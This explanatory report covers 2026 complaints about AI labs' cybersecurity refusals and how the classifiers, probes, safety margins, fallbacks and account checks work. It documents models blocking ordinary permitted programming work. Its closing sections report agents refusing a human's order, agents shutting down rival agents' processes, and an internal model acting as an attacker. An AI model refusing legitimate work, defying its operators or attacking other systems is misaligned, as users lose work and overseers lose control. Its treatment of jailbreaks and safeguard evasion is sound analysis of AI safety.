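# User complaints about AI cybersecurity refusals and their effect on lab safety decisions

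## What AI labs restrict in cybersecurity and how a request is blocked

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, limit what those models will do with software vulnerabilities, exploits and malware. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code or a method that uses such a flaw to make the software do something its owner did not intend. The labs tightened these limits during 2026, as their models became better at finding and exploiting flaws. In June, SC Media reported complaints from developers and security professionals that the limits also stopped harmless work.

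Suppose a developer suspects that the login page of her own product lets strangers in without a password. She asks Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic offers to the general public, for a short script that bypasses the login, known as a proof of concept. She wants to confirm the flaw before spending a week on the fix. Her purpose is legitimate, but an automated system running alongside the model detects a request for an exploit, and an older Anthropic model replies instead, with a notice about the switch.

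Her message could not have shown whether her request was legitimate, because a thief who found the same login page would ask for the same script and could just as easily claim that the product was his. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that might come from somebody about to repair the code or to attack it. Help that is useful for both attack and defence is usually called dual-use. Anthropic says the difference between a legitimate and a harmful case depends on context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model cannot verify either from the conversation alone.

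The labs therefore sort requests mainly by the kind of activity, based on how much each kind helps an attacker compared with a defender. In this field, a "false positive" is a block on a request that the rule was not meant to cover, such as a request for help with an ordinary page layout bug. The developer's case was not a false positive, because Anthropic's rule deliberately covers exploit writing, even by honest people. A more accurate detector would still have blocked her request.

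### The models and their names

Anthropic's models are all named Claude. Sonnet and Opus are its established classes, and Opus is the more capable of the two. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a class above Opus called Mythos. It gave the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing.

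Fable, which arrived in June, is the same model as Mythos. They have identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has some of those safeguards relaxed and is available to organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic has since updated both together, to 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November.

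Fable's failure to help with an exploit does not reflect a lack of skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical report released with the models, describes a test built on known crashes in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. With the safeguards off and some of the browser's usual defences absent, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5, released in July, did so in 131. Anthropic did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1 because its safeguards were triggered on every cyber capability test and an older model, Opus 4.8, responded instead.

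According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this programming model was the first the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule it out. By late November, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for programmers who connect their own software to its models, listed GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level above.

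### What each lab prohibits, restricts and allows

Anthropic published a detailed list for Fable 5 in early July and has since changed parts of it. OpenAI set out its categories in February, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Google's rules on security are in its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which covers all its generative products. The column below follows the December 2024 version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
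|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited for everyone | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion | Working malware, credential theft, data theft and destructive acts against other people's systems | Content that facilitates malware, phishing or the disruption of services |
| Restricted as dual-use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws in compiled programs | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by autonomous agents, large-scale scanning | No separate category |
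| Open to everyone | Secure coding, repair of known flaws, log analysis, finding flaws in source code | Educational and legitimate security requests that carry low risk | No list of permitted security tasks |

Anthropic's July list sorts activities into four categories by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. "Prohibited use" covers activities that are far more useful to attackers, such as writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. "High-risk dual use" covers activities that have a high potential for harm but that security professionals carry out every day. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its systems and report the weak points, may have to develop an exploit. Anthropic wrote in July that it expected to block this kind of work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors.

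The "low-risk dual use" category leans towards defensive work, such as scanning systems that are open to the public internet or finding flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic does not consider these requests highly concerning, but it blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. The "benign" category covers ordinary defensive and IT work, such as debugging and incident response, which the classifiers are not supposed to block. Fraud, cheating in games and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets fall outside the scheme, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these.

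Anthropic's prohibited list includes some techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as evading antivirus software or moving data out of a network. A company may want to try these on its own systems to see whether its alarms go off. Anthropic prohibits them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

The rule on vulnerability discovery has changed the most. In July, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find only flaws that other widely available models could also find. Since Fable 5.1, the rule has depended on what the user supplies. Anyone may ask Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text programmers write, but its safeguards still block the same search in a compiled binary, the machine-readable file customers receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of what they defend, while attackers often do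 not. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary.

The developer with the faulty login page can now get Fable's help with only part of her task. She can give it her source code and ask it to find and repair the flaw, but she cannot have it write the script that proves the flaw is exploitable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, lists exploit generation and penetration testing among the tasks that Fable 5.2 blocks.

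Anthropic applies a similar split to its less powerful models. The July version of *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists ransomware code and the mass removal of data from a network as examples of prohibited use, and exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools as examples of high-risk dual use. The models block both categories by default, but security professionals can apply to have only the dual-use blocks lifted. In October, Anthropic rewrote this help page as *Cyber Verification Program* and described the permanent bans more by their effects, including extortion, election interference and physical damage. Any request with a stated malicious intent is also prohibited, whatever the user's status.

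OpenAI's February categories look similar, but its default was more permissive. Anyone logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex for high-risk dual-use work, subject to monitoring, and only those who did so often had to prove their identity. Anthropic's Fable blocks such work from the first request. OpenAI has since become somewhat more restrictive, at least for its specialist cyber models, which customers can use only with separate approval.

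The labs also classify some tasks differently. Malware analysis, which means taking malware apart to see how it works, is routine for defenders. Anthropic categorised it as benign in July. In February, OpenAI listed it with penetration testing among the uses supported by its programme for trusted customers. Anthropic is not entirely consistent either, since its October page lists malware analysis as something that verified users gain access to. A security team that switches models can therefore find that a task it could do freely now has conditions attached.

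Google's policy leaves much more to judgement. It forbids compromising the security of other people's services or Google's, and trying to get round the safety filters. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. A security researcher can read this as permitting or prohibiting their work, and the policy has no examples from security work to show which reading is right.

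### How the layers work

Anthropic and OpenAI both use several safeguards together, so that a request which gets past one may still meet another.

Labs restrict cybersecurity help partly by training the model to decline certain requests. When the model turns a user down in its own answer, that is a refusal in the strict sense. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to comply fully with low-risk dual-use requests and to refuse or tone down practical help with things like malware and credential theft. For high-risk dual-use information, it trained the model to "safe-complete", or answer as helpfully as it can while leaving out the risky part. The developer might get an explanation of how login flaws like hers arise and how to close them, but no script. Labs don't rely on training alone, because people find jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

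Classifiers address that weakness. A classifier is a separate AI system that monitors the exchange and can stop the main model from responding. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages.

The first stage uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These numbers contain information about the text's subject, and researchers can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognize a particular subject from them. Anthropic runs a cybersecurity probe on all of Fable's traffic. Because the model already computes the activations, the probe adds little computation, which matters when it checks every conversation, including those unrelated to cybersecurity.

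Traffic that the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to the second stage, a language model trained as a classifier. The classifier decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's verdict into account. The probe mainly has to recognise the subject, so if the developer asks Fable to repair the login flaw and then asks for the script that exploits it, the probe could reasonably flag both requests. The classifier should let the repair through and block the script.

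To build the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of cyber exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks that automated systems had generated to break the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, running commands and using tools over many steps, because it considers these the route to widespread abuse. In Anthropic's own test for Fable 5.1, the classifiers reached the ceiling on harmful examples from the categories they are meant to cover. The company chose those examples itself, and the test measures only coverage. Anthropic separately tests how well the classifiers withstand deliberate evasion.

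OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex also had two tiers. A fast classifier determined whether the content concerned cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such content. A slower reasoning model then assigned the content to one of OpenAI's categories and determined whether the user could safely see it. The main technical difference from Anthropic's design is that the first tier, as OpenAI describes it, examines the visible exchange (prompts, answers and the commands the model issues to its tools), whereas Anthropic's probe examines the model's internals. OpenAI said that it had tuned the system to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, and that the system would sometimes block low-risk use by accident.

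The result of a block depends on the product. A blocked Fable request usually goes to a less capable model, which is called a fallback or rerouting. Anthropic argued at the June launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal, and it tells users whenever it switches models. Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, although blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5. In February, OpenAI similarly rerouted some high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model, which was GPT-5.2 in its Codex programming tool.

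A fallback does not guarantee an answer. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, which block exploitation by default for users Anthropic has not verified. If Fable refuses to help with the developer's script, Opus may refuse to write it too. If Fable mistakenly blocks a milder request, such as a question about firewall settings, she still gets a competent answer from a somewhat weaker model.

When a business builds OpenAI's models into its own software, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model if suspicious activity passes a threshold. The business's program then receives an error code instead of an answer. For organisations that have arranged for OpenAI to store none of their data, individual requests can also fail with an error, sometimes partway through a response.

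Such a withdrawal is part of the last layer, which applies to the account rather than the single request. This layer exists partly because an attacker can break a large job into small steps that each look harmless. OpenAI calls this mosaic decomposition and lists it as a risk that remains despite its safeguards. OpenAI keeps a running tally of risky behaviour for each account, with strikes and expert review. Depending on what it finds, it may warn the user, limit the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

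Account-level measures can also affect people who asked for nothing unusual. If a company sells an app built on an OpenAI model without attaching an identifier to each customer, OpenAI may suspend the whole company when one customer's requests look suspicious. Identifiers let OpenAI cut off only that customer, after human review and warnings. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

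A lab can also loosen its rules for particular accounts. Both companies run verification programmes that place fewer restrictions on users whose identity and work they have checked. These programmes are the closest either company has come to supplying the context missing from the text of a request.

### Main events of 2026

- **5 February:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with the safeguards for High cyber capability, and starts Trusted Access for Cyber.
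- **7 April:** Anthropic publishes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withholds from the general public.
- **9 June:** Anthropic launches Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders.
- **12 June:** Anthropic suspends both models after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 is back with a new classifier, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.
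- **Early July:** Anthropic publishes its four categories of cyber use and a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks.
- **24 July:** Anthropic publishes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8.
- **1 September:** Anthropic publishes the system card for Fable 5.1, which may search source code for vulnerabilities for any user.
- **6 October:** Anthropic extends its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models and divides it into three levels of access.
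- **9 November:** Anthropic announces Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026); early tests show about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1.
- **By 25 November:** OpenAI lists GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity.

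## The users' case: restrictions stop legitimate work

The developers and security professionals who complained in 2026 mostly described work they considered routine, such as changing a test, maintaining a company's servers or checking whether a known attack would succeed against their own product. They argue that the restrictions slow or stop this work, leaving the systems they look after exposed in the meantime. Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, calls this effect the "safety penalty". It is mainly concerned about the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. Most of these teams cannot afford to build and run a leading model, so they depend on a handful of providers and on what those providers choose to block.

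### February: Codex switches models

A week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a subscriber to one of its paid plans noticed that the model had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different to work with. The subscriber turned on the logs in Codex and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. The complaint in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, was mainly that the product had given no sign of the change. A follow-up in the thread reports that the switch happened again even after verification on OpenAI's page for security users.

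The log is better evidence than most complaints offer because it records which model produced the response, but it does not record why OpenAI switched models. The subscriber also did not describe the work in progress, so readers could not judge whether OpenAI's monitor had made a mistake.

Other customers were angry about the identity check. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user accused the company of taking the model back from people through "false triggers about cybersecurity". The same post quoted OpenAI's explanation that rerouted users could regain access by verifying themselves and that the company planned to add notices to all versions of Codex. Until then, a customer could lose the model without learning that a security check was the reason. The poster also suspected OpenAI of quietly testing different models on its customers. The poster offered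 no proof, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when switches go unexplained.

In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, another thread on the same forum, a user had tried for three days to select the new model in the online version of Codex. A second user blamed the requirement for government identification and a selfie video, adding that "Paying $2400 a year is not enough". The first user then pointed out that the model was available in Codex's command-line version. The identity check may therefore not have been the reason it was unavailable online, especially since OpenAI's stated policy required the check only for frequent high-risk work.

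The notices had arrived by the end of April, when *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a message inside the product that told users about a switch to the weaker model. Daniel Vaughan, who runs an independent site about Codex, also pointed to dozens of false positives that users had reported on GitHub, where many developers store code and report faults. If a user's work triggered the monitor repeatedly, OpenAI could send all of that user's requests to the weaker model until the user verified their identity or the measure expired.

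### April: Opus 4.7 blocks ordinary programming

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it described the model as clearly better than Opus 4.6 at difficult programming and reported that users were confidently giving it their hardest work. But some customers of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several labs, could not get Opus 4.7 to do anything.

In the thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one customer reported working on an internal software project with Opus 4.6 for a few weeks without trouble. With Opus 4.7, every action produced a message saying that Anthropic's usage policy did not allow it. The customer could think of no reason why the project would break the policy and could not switch back to Opus 4.6. Another user in the thread reported that the same message appeared at random.

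*Claude opus 4.7* (2026) reports blocks on requests with no apparent cybersecurity content, such as changing a setting from true to false or writing "Hello, world!", the traditional first exercise for new programmers. The blocks became more frequent even when the author repeated the same prompt. A technical fault or some other part of the conversation may have caused them. The author listed the model as both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, which makes the report less reliable as evidence about the newer version.

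Cursor's reply to a third customer is stronger evidence. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, the company said that the error came directly from Anthropic, that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than 4.6, and that it was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. Cursor had an interest in showing that it was not at fault, but it could also see errors from many customers, which no single complainant can.

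The Register, a technology news site, found more than 30 GitHub reports from April of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocking content that appeared harmless. Such complaints had risen steeply since October 2025, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarised The Register's findings. Users reported that Claude refused prompts in Russian and flagged material from a cybersecurity training lab. Some of the blocked work, including research on the structure of biological molecules, was unrelated to computer security.

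Anthropic's main answer to security professionals is its verification programme, but some users reported that their approved exemptions did not work when they connected through the API, the interface that programs use to reach the model. This failure undermines the programme because verified users still could not do the work it was meant to allow.

More than 30 reports in a month is a small number for a widely used product. Most people who encounter an error never report it, and a new release or press attention can prompt more people to do so. The rise is still good evidence that something changed for users in the spring, especially alongside Cursor's account. But the reports can't be used to calculate the share of requests that Claude blocks, which requires counts of requests that only the labs and a few testers have.

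Similar complaints about OpenAI continued through the summer. In July, Vaughan (2026) listed at least ten substantial reports of false positives in Codex since April. OpenAI's system blocked one user during routine server administration and another during work on mobile phone networks for a government. It repeatedly interrupted a third user who was maintaining a code collection on their own machine. A professional network defender wrote that the classifiers for GPT-5.6 had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for that work.

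### June: Fable 5 and the limits users could not see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, but gave users no notice of separate limits on using the model to develop advanced AI. Customers objected that the company was selling them its best model but deliberately and invisibly giving them less in some conversations.

Anthropic reversed the decision within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and apologised. The company explained to developers why it had hidden the limits, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the explanation on his blog. People can try variations against a visible safeguard until one gets through, so it has to be robust, and building a robust safeguard takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic said this had let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

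Users wanted to know when a safeguard was affecting their work, and they wanted fewer mistaken blocks. According to Anthropic, telling users about the safeguards made it harder to reduce mistaken blocks. The company warned Fortune that people might see more false positives while it adjusted the classifiers. Willison preferred that Anthropic drop the refusals on AI development altogether.

The hidden limits affected users' trust in the company's other restrictions, though they did not concern cybersecurity. Fortune noted that Anthropic had already faced a wave of complaints earlier in the year from developers who accused it of making unannounced changes that worsened Claude Code's performance. After such episodes, a developer who gets a poor answer has some reason to wonder whether the model failed or the company intervened.

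### July: why testers need working exploits

In July, security researchers whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission explained to the news site TechCrunch why blocking exploits is a problem for defence. Their accounts also appear in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (roughly, "Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain"), an article for the Russian outlet SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026).

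Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argued that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Code that looks vulnerable may be impossible for an attacker to reach, exploitable only in a rare configuration, or much less dangerous than the developers feared.

The developer who suspects that her login page lets strangers in can test it with a script that sends the malformed request. Another part of her system might reject the request before it reaches the faulty code, in which case the week she plans to spend on the repair would be better spent elsewhere. If the script gets her in, she knows that the repair is urgent and can see what a stranger could reach. Once she has changed the code, she can run the script again, and if it still works, the repair has failed. Without the script, she has to rely on reading the code, and she has already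 missed the mistake that way.

This complaint is stronger than the ones about harmless requests because it challenges the rule itself, not just how the labs apply it. Anley's point implies that defenders who are allowed to search for flaws and fix them, but can't get a proof of concept, have only a list of suspected flaws. The labs still face the problem that an attacker could use the same proof of concept.

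The researchers' experiences differed by employer. An employee of a smartphone component maker that was not in a verification programme said the model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task and was almost useless for hunting bugs. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, said his firm relied much less on these services. His colleagues used leading online models mainly for reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program functions without its source code. They preferred to find bugs and build exploits on local systems so that the material never left the company's control. An undisclosed vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so Crowdfense would have reason to keep that work in-house even if the labs removed every restriction.

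In the autumn, users reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was blocking reverse engineering too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*.

### November: an engineer tries to secure his own service

Herman Õunapuu, a senior product engineer, decided to check his product's security after hackers had raised the freezer temperatures at an Estonian supermarket. He asked Claude Code whether there were any easy improvements, and it found an oversight that needed a one-line fix. He told it to go ahead, but the safeguards stopped the work.

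His account, *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), is angry. He controlled the product and could prove it, he was responsible for its data, and the law required him to protect that data. Anthropic tells people in his position to apply for verification. He objected to showing a passport or identity card, waiting several business days, and giving up any special arrangement that kept his data from being stored, without a guarantee of approval.

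When a new exploit becomes public, Õunapuu wants to find out whether somebody could adapt it to attack his service. Claude had refused his earlier requests for help with this and directed him to an older model, which also tried to stop him. In the end he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model running on servers in the EU. It demonstrated the flaw, helped him fix it, and confirmed that the fix worked.

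Õunapuu's account seems to combine two problems. If Claude blocked the one-line fix, that was a false positive. But the demonstration GLM provided and the adaptation of public attack code both count as exploit work, which Anthropic blocks on purpose. Õunapuu does not quote the request that triggered the block or name the Claude model he was using, so his post doesn't show which rule applied. The distinction made little difference to him because he needed both the fix and the demonstration.

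He also argues on moral grounds that this tool should be treated no differently from kitchen knives, which shops sell without asking for identification even though they can seriously injure someone. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a knife cannot search thousands of systems for a way in, and a stolen password can harm people in another country whom the thief will never meet. But he is right that the check falls on people who apply openly, while a criminal can avoid it by using a model with no safeguards.

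Õunapuu also suggests, without offering evidence, that Anthropic may want to provoke regulation that protects it from competitors before it goes public. Better filters would not remove the resentment behind his other charge, that AI companies use their strongest tools freely while restricting the people who must cope with the results.

### What would satisfy the complainants

A more accurate classifier would help the Cursor customer who could not change a setting, but Anley and the developer with the login page need the rules to change.

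Inconsistent responses also disrupt work. Antipov reports complaints that the same request can get a detailed answer one day, a trimmed one another day and a refusal on a third, even for verified users. A tester can work around a strict rule by using another tool for that part of the job. Planning is harder when the rule seems to change overnight, and people begin to spend their time wording requests instead of analysing code. The inconsistency also makes complaints hard to investigate, because a lab that repeats the request may get a good answer.

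Paying customers have another grievance when they choose one model and receive another. With OpenAI's notices and Anthropic's visible fallback, users at least know about the switch and can decide whether to trust the answer, but they still don't get the model they paid for. Customers also lose work when a new version blocks a project that ran without trouble on the old one, as happened with Opus 4.7. Advance warning or the option to stay on the old version would have prevented much of that loss, however accurate the filter was.

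None of these changes would settle who decides whether a person's work is legitimate. OpenAI and Anthropic each make that decision themselves, using documents they select. Õunapuu thinks being responsible for his own service is enough to make his work on it legitimate. He would hold this position even if the classifier never made a mistake and the company answered every application within an hour.

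Other users ask for much less. According to Antipov, the dispute is about precision, and researchers want the labs to admit more verified teams, describe permitted work more clearly, and act against particular abuses instead of whole categories of technical request. Some researchers do not consider the filters a serious obstacle, because they look for vulnerabilities themselves and use AI to explain unfamiliar code, work out what a function does, or write small supporting tools. The restrictions therefore most affect people who want the model to carry out the attack work from start to finish.

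Even in the Cursor threads, the labs got some sympathy. One user blamed the blocks on "safetyism" and expected them to get stricter as models improved, but accepted that Anthropic would try to reduce false positives and called that a very hard problem. The user recommended finding a provider with a different view of the balance.

### Do the safeguards make models misbehave?

In November, simeon_c (2026), who had supported strong safeguards, raised a different objection on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* argues that protecting a model against misuse can cause misalignment, meaning that the model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. If this is correct, the restrictions can do harm beyond lost work.

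The essay argues that modern safeguards have to withstand persistent and sophisticated manipulation, and that a model that resists all of it is firmer than any human. It proposes that training achieves this by making the model something like paranoid about the forbidden subject, and that the paranoia then spreads to related subjects, including legitimate security work. There, the model may treat its user as an enemy or take drastic steps to keep control of the situation.

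The essay was a response to an incident involving AI agents and the writer's cofounder, known as Davidad. The title refers to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer refuses an astronaut's order to let him back in. According to simeon_c, the AI refused in the same way. The essay calls this a direct consequence of the safeguards, but does not name the model, the task or the steps that led to the refusal. A confused instruction, a conflict between agents or a fault in the software around them could also have caused it. The essay does not rule these out, so the incident does not show that the safeguards were the cause.

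Other incidents from 2026 point to different causes. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several AI agents access to one computer system and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they were fighting because they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose, and they shut down each other's processes. The task was ordinary programming that did not involve exploits or malware, and the incompatible instructions are enough to explain how the conflict began. The experiment did not compare these agents with agents that lacked safety training, so such training may still have made them quicker to suspect hostility.

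An incident at OpenAI in July is a more direct problem for the theory. A model used inside the company behaved as an attacker, and *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, an article by the technology services company WWT, reports that this model had its refusals removed. If safeguards against cyber misuse were the main source of aggressive behaviour, a model without refusals should have been among the least likely to show it. Against Moloch's newsletter *AI Radar #35* instead attributes the behaviour to OpenAI training the model too ambitiously on long tasks, which made it overly aggressive in pursuing its goals. The case shows that a model can be dangerous in this way without working refusals, but it does not disprove simeon_c's idea, because some effects of earlier safety training could remain after a lab removes the refusals.

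The theory also fits some of the restrictions that users complain about better than others, since many of the blocks on Fable come from classifiers rather than the model's own training. The essay tentatively suggests that classifiers might have a similar effect, because a triggered filter ends the agent's run and the agent could come to treat that as a threat to its existence. For this to happen, the model would have to anticipate the filter and care about continuing, and the filter's presence doesn't imply either.

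The essay proposes experiments that could separate these possibilities. In one, researchers would give a model a series of tasks that move gradually from cybersecurity to unrelated subjects, and measure how often it acts against the user. The theory predicts that this rate will rise steeply as the tasks get closer to cybersecurity. Outside teams could run this test without a lab's help, but it would not be enough alone, because security tasks also involve adversaries, deception and access to powerful tools, any of which might encourage bad behaviour. Researchers would also need to run another of the proposed experiments, which keeps the tasks the same and varies the strength of both the trained refusals and the filters.

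A third proposal is for OpenAI and Anthropic to each count how many recent serious cyberattacks involved their models. Each company would double its share of the attacks to estimate the share for both. If that estimate exceeded half, simeon_c would consider the case for removing the trained cyber safeguards obvious. The doubling assumes that the two companies have similar shares. More importantly, the count would leave out attacks that the safeguards prevented, so even a high figure could not show that removing the safeguards would do little harm.

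The writer nevertheless currently favours removing most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters that end an agent's run, and helping companies adopt AI for defence on a large scale. For biological weapons, the writer would keep the classifiers but remove the trained refusals. The writer accepts that removing the cybersecurity safeguards would make unskilled attackers more capable, but expects law-abiding companies to gain more. These changes go much further than most of the complaints call for, and the case for them depends on a causal link that the proposed experiments have not yet established.

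## The labs' case: some harmless requests must be blocked

Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their safeguards stop honest work. When OpenAI introduced its identity checks in February, it said that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". In June, Anthropic said that it knowingly blocks requests it believes are harmless. Both companies argue that one missed attacker can do far more damage than a mistaken block, and they treat the restrictions as a condition of releasing their strongest models to the public.

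### The safety margin

The fullest explanation is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026 as the company prepared to bring the model back. Anthropic sorts requests by how dangerous they look. Clearly benign requests should get an answer. Ambiguous requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, plainly concern cybersecurity but could serve defence. Harmful requests, such as those to build a chain of exploits, are plainly dangerous. The classifiers block both ambiguous and harmful requests.

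The classifiers make mistakes, and some users deliberately try to fool them. Anthropic therefore blocks some probably harmless requests as well as the ambiguous ones, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The probably harmless requests blocked this way make up the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a user finds a wording that makes any request look slightly safer than it is. Without a margin, that wording could get an ambiguous request through. If the margin is wide, it unblocks only requests that were barely blocked, and those were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as one.

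A margin gives much less protection against a technique that unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and almost none against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a class of them. Anthropic relies on its other layers for those. It thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible, and aims to make such jailbreaks take so much time and so many resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

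The argument for blocking some harmless requests as a safety margin depends on people accepting that a breach of the margin does little harm. In June, a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more benign requests during routine coding. If a lab has to defend the margin as firmly as the dangerous material it protects, it needs a second margin around the first, which blocks a few more requests from honest users.

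Anthropic calls blocks inside the margin "false positives", although it set the classifiers to produce them. The behavior a developer reports is therefore intended. Anthropic could narrow the margin with a more accurate classifier, but not by correcting individual mistakes.

### Why Anthropic treats exploits differently from flaws

Chris Anley of NCC Group objected that defenders often need an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. In early July, Anthropic gave its reasons for blocking exploits. It accepts the long-standing view among security professionals that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or by studying a security patch. Many organisations take days or weeks to install a patch, and a model that wrote exploits automatically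 would give attackers more of that time to exploit unpatched systems.

This explains why offering exploits to everyone is dangerous, but it does not address Anley's point, since Anthropic itself accepts in its July list that security professionals need exploits for their daily work.

Anthropic also adjusts its restrictions to what a model can do. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains far behind at exploiting them. Anthropic gave Opus 5 looser classifiers, which it expected to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

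### Restrictions as the price of release

A lab that considers a model too dangerous for unrestricted use can also keep it from the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that even the best human bug hunter would struggle to find. The model could also write exploits for them.

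Anthropic then tested its safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7, which its announcement described as the first of the less capable models it had promised to use for this purpose. During training, the company had also experimented with selectively reducing the model's cyber abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) quotes the company's hope that lessons from real use would help it work towards "a broad release of Mythos-class models".

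Testing safeguards on a weaker model is sensible, because a failure does less damage. But it meant that the customers who complained in April were part of a trial for the later release of a different model. Many of them had been using Opus 4.6, which had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests, so the trial took away access they already had.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly". In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, described them as "deliberately more conservative" and said she expected fewer benign requests to go to the weaker model over time. Three weeks later, Anthropic said it had known that the false positives would frustrate users, but had accepted them so that it could make the model's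 other abilities widely available.

This was a good trade for most customers. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Security professionals got less from the launch, but they could still use Opus 4.8 as before. They had less reason to complain than the April customers, who lost help they were already getting.

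Anthropic applied the same trade-off more strictly in biology, where it initially sent most requests to Opus 4.8. It justified the many false positives by arguing that misuse of Fable in biology "could potentially be catastrophic".

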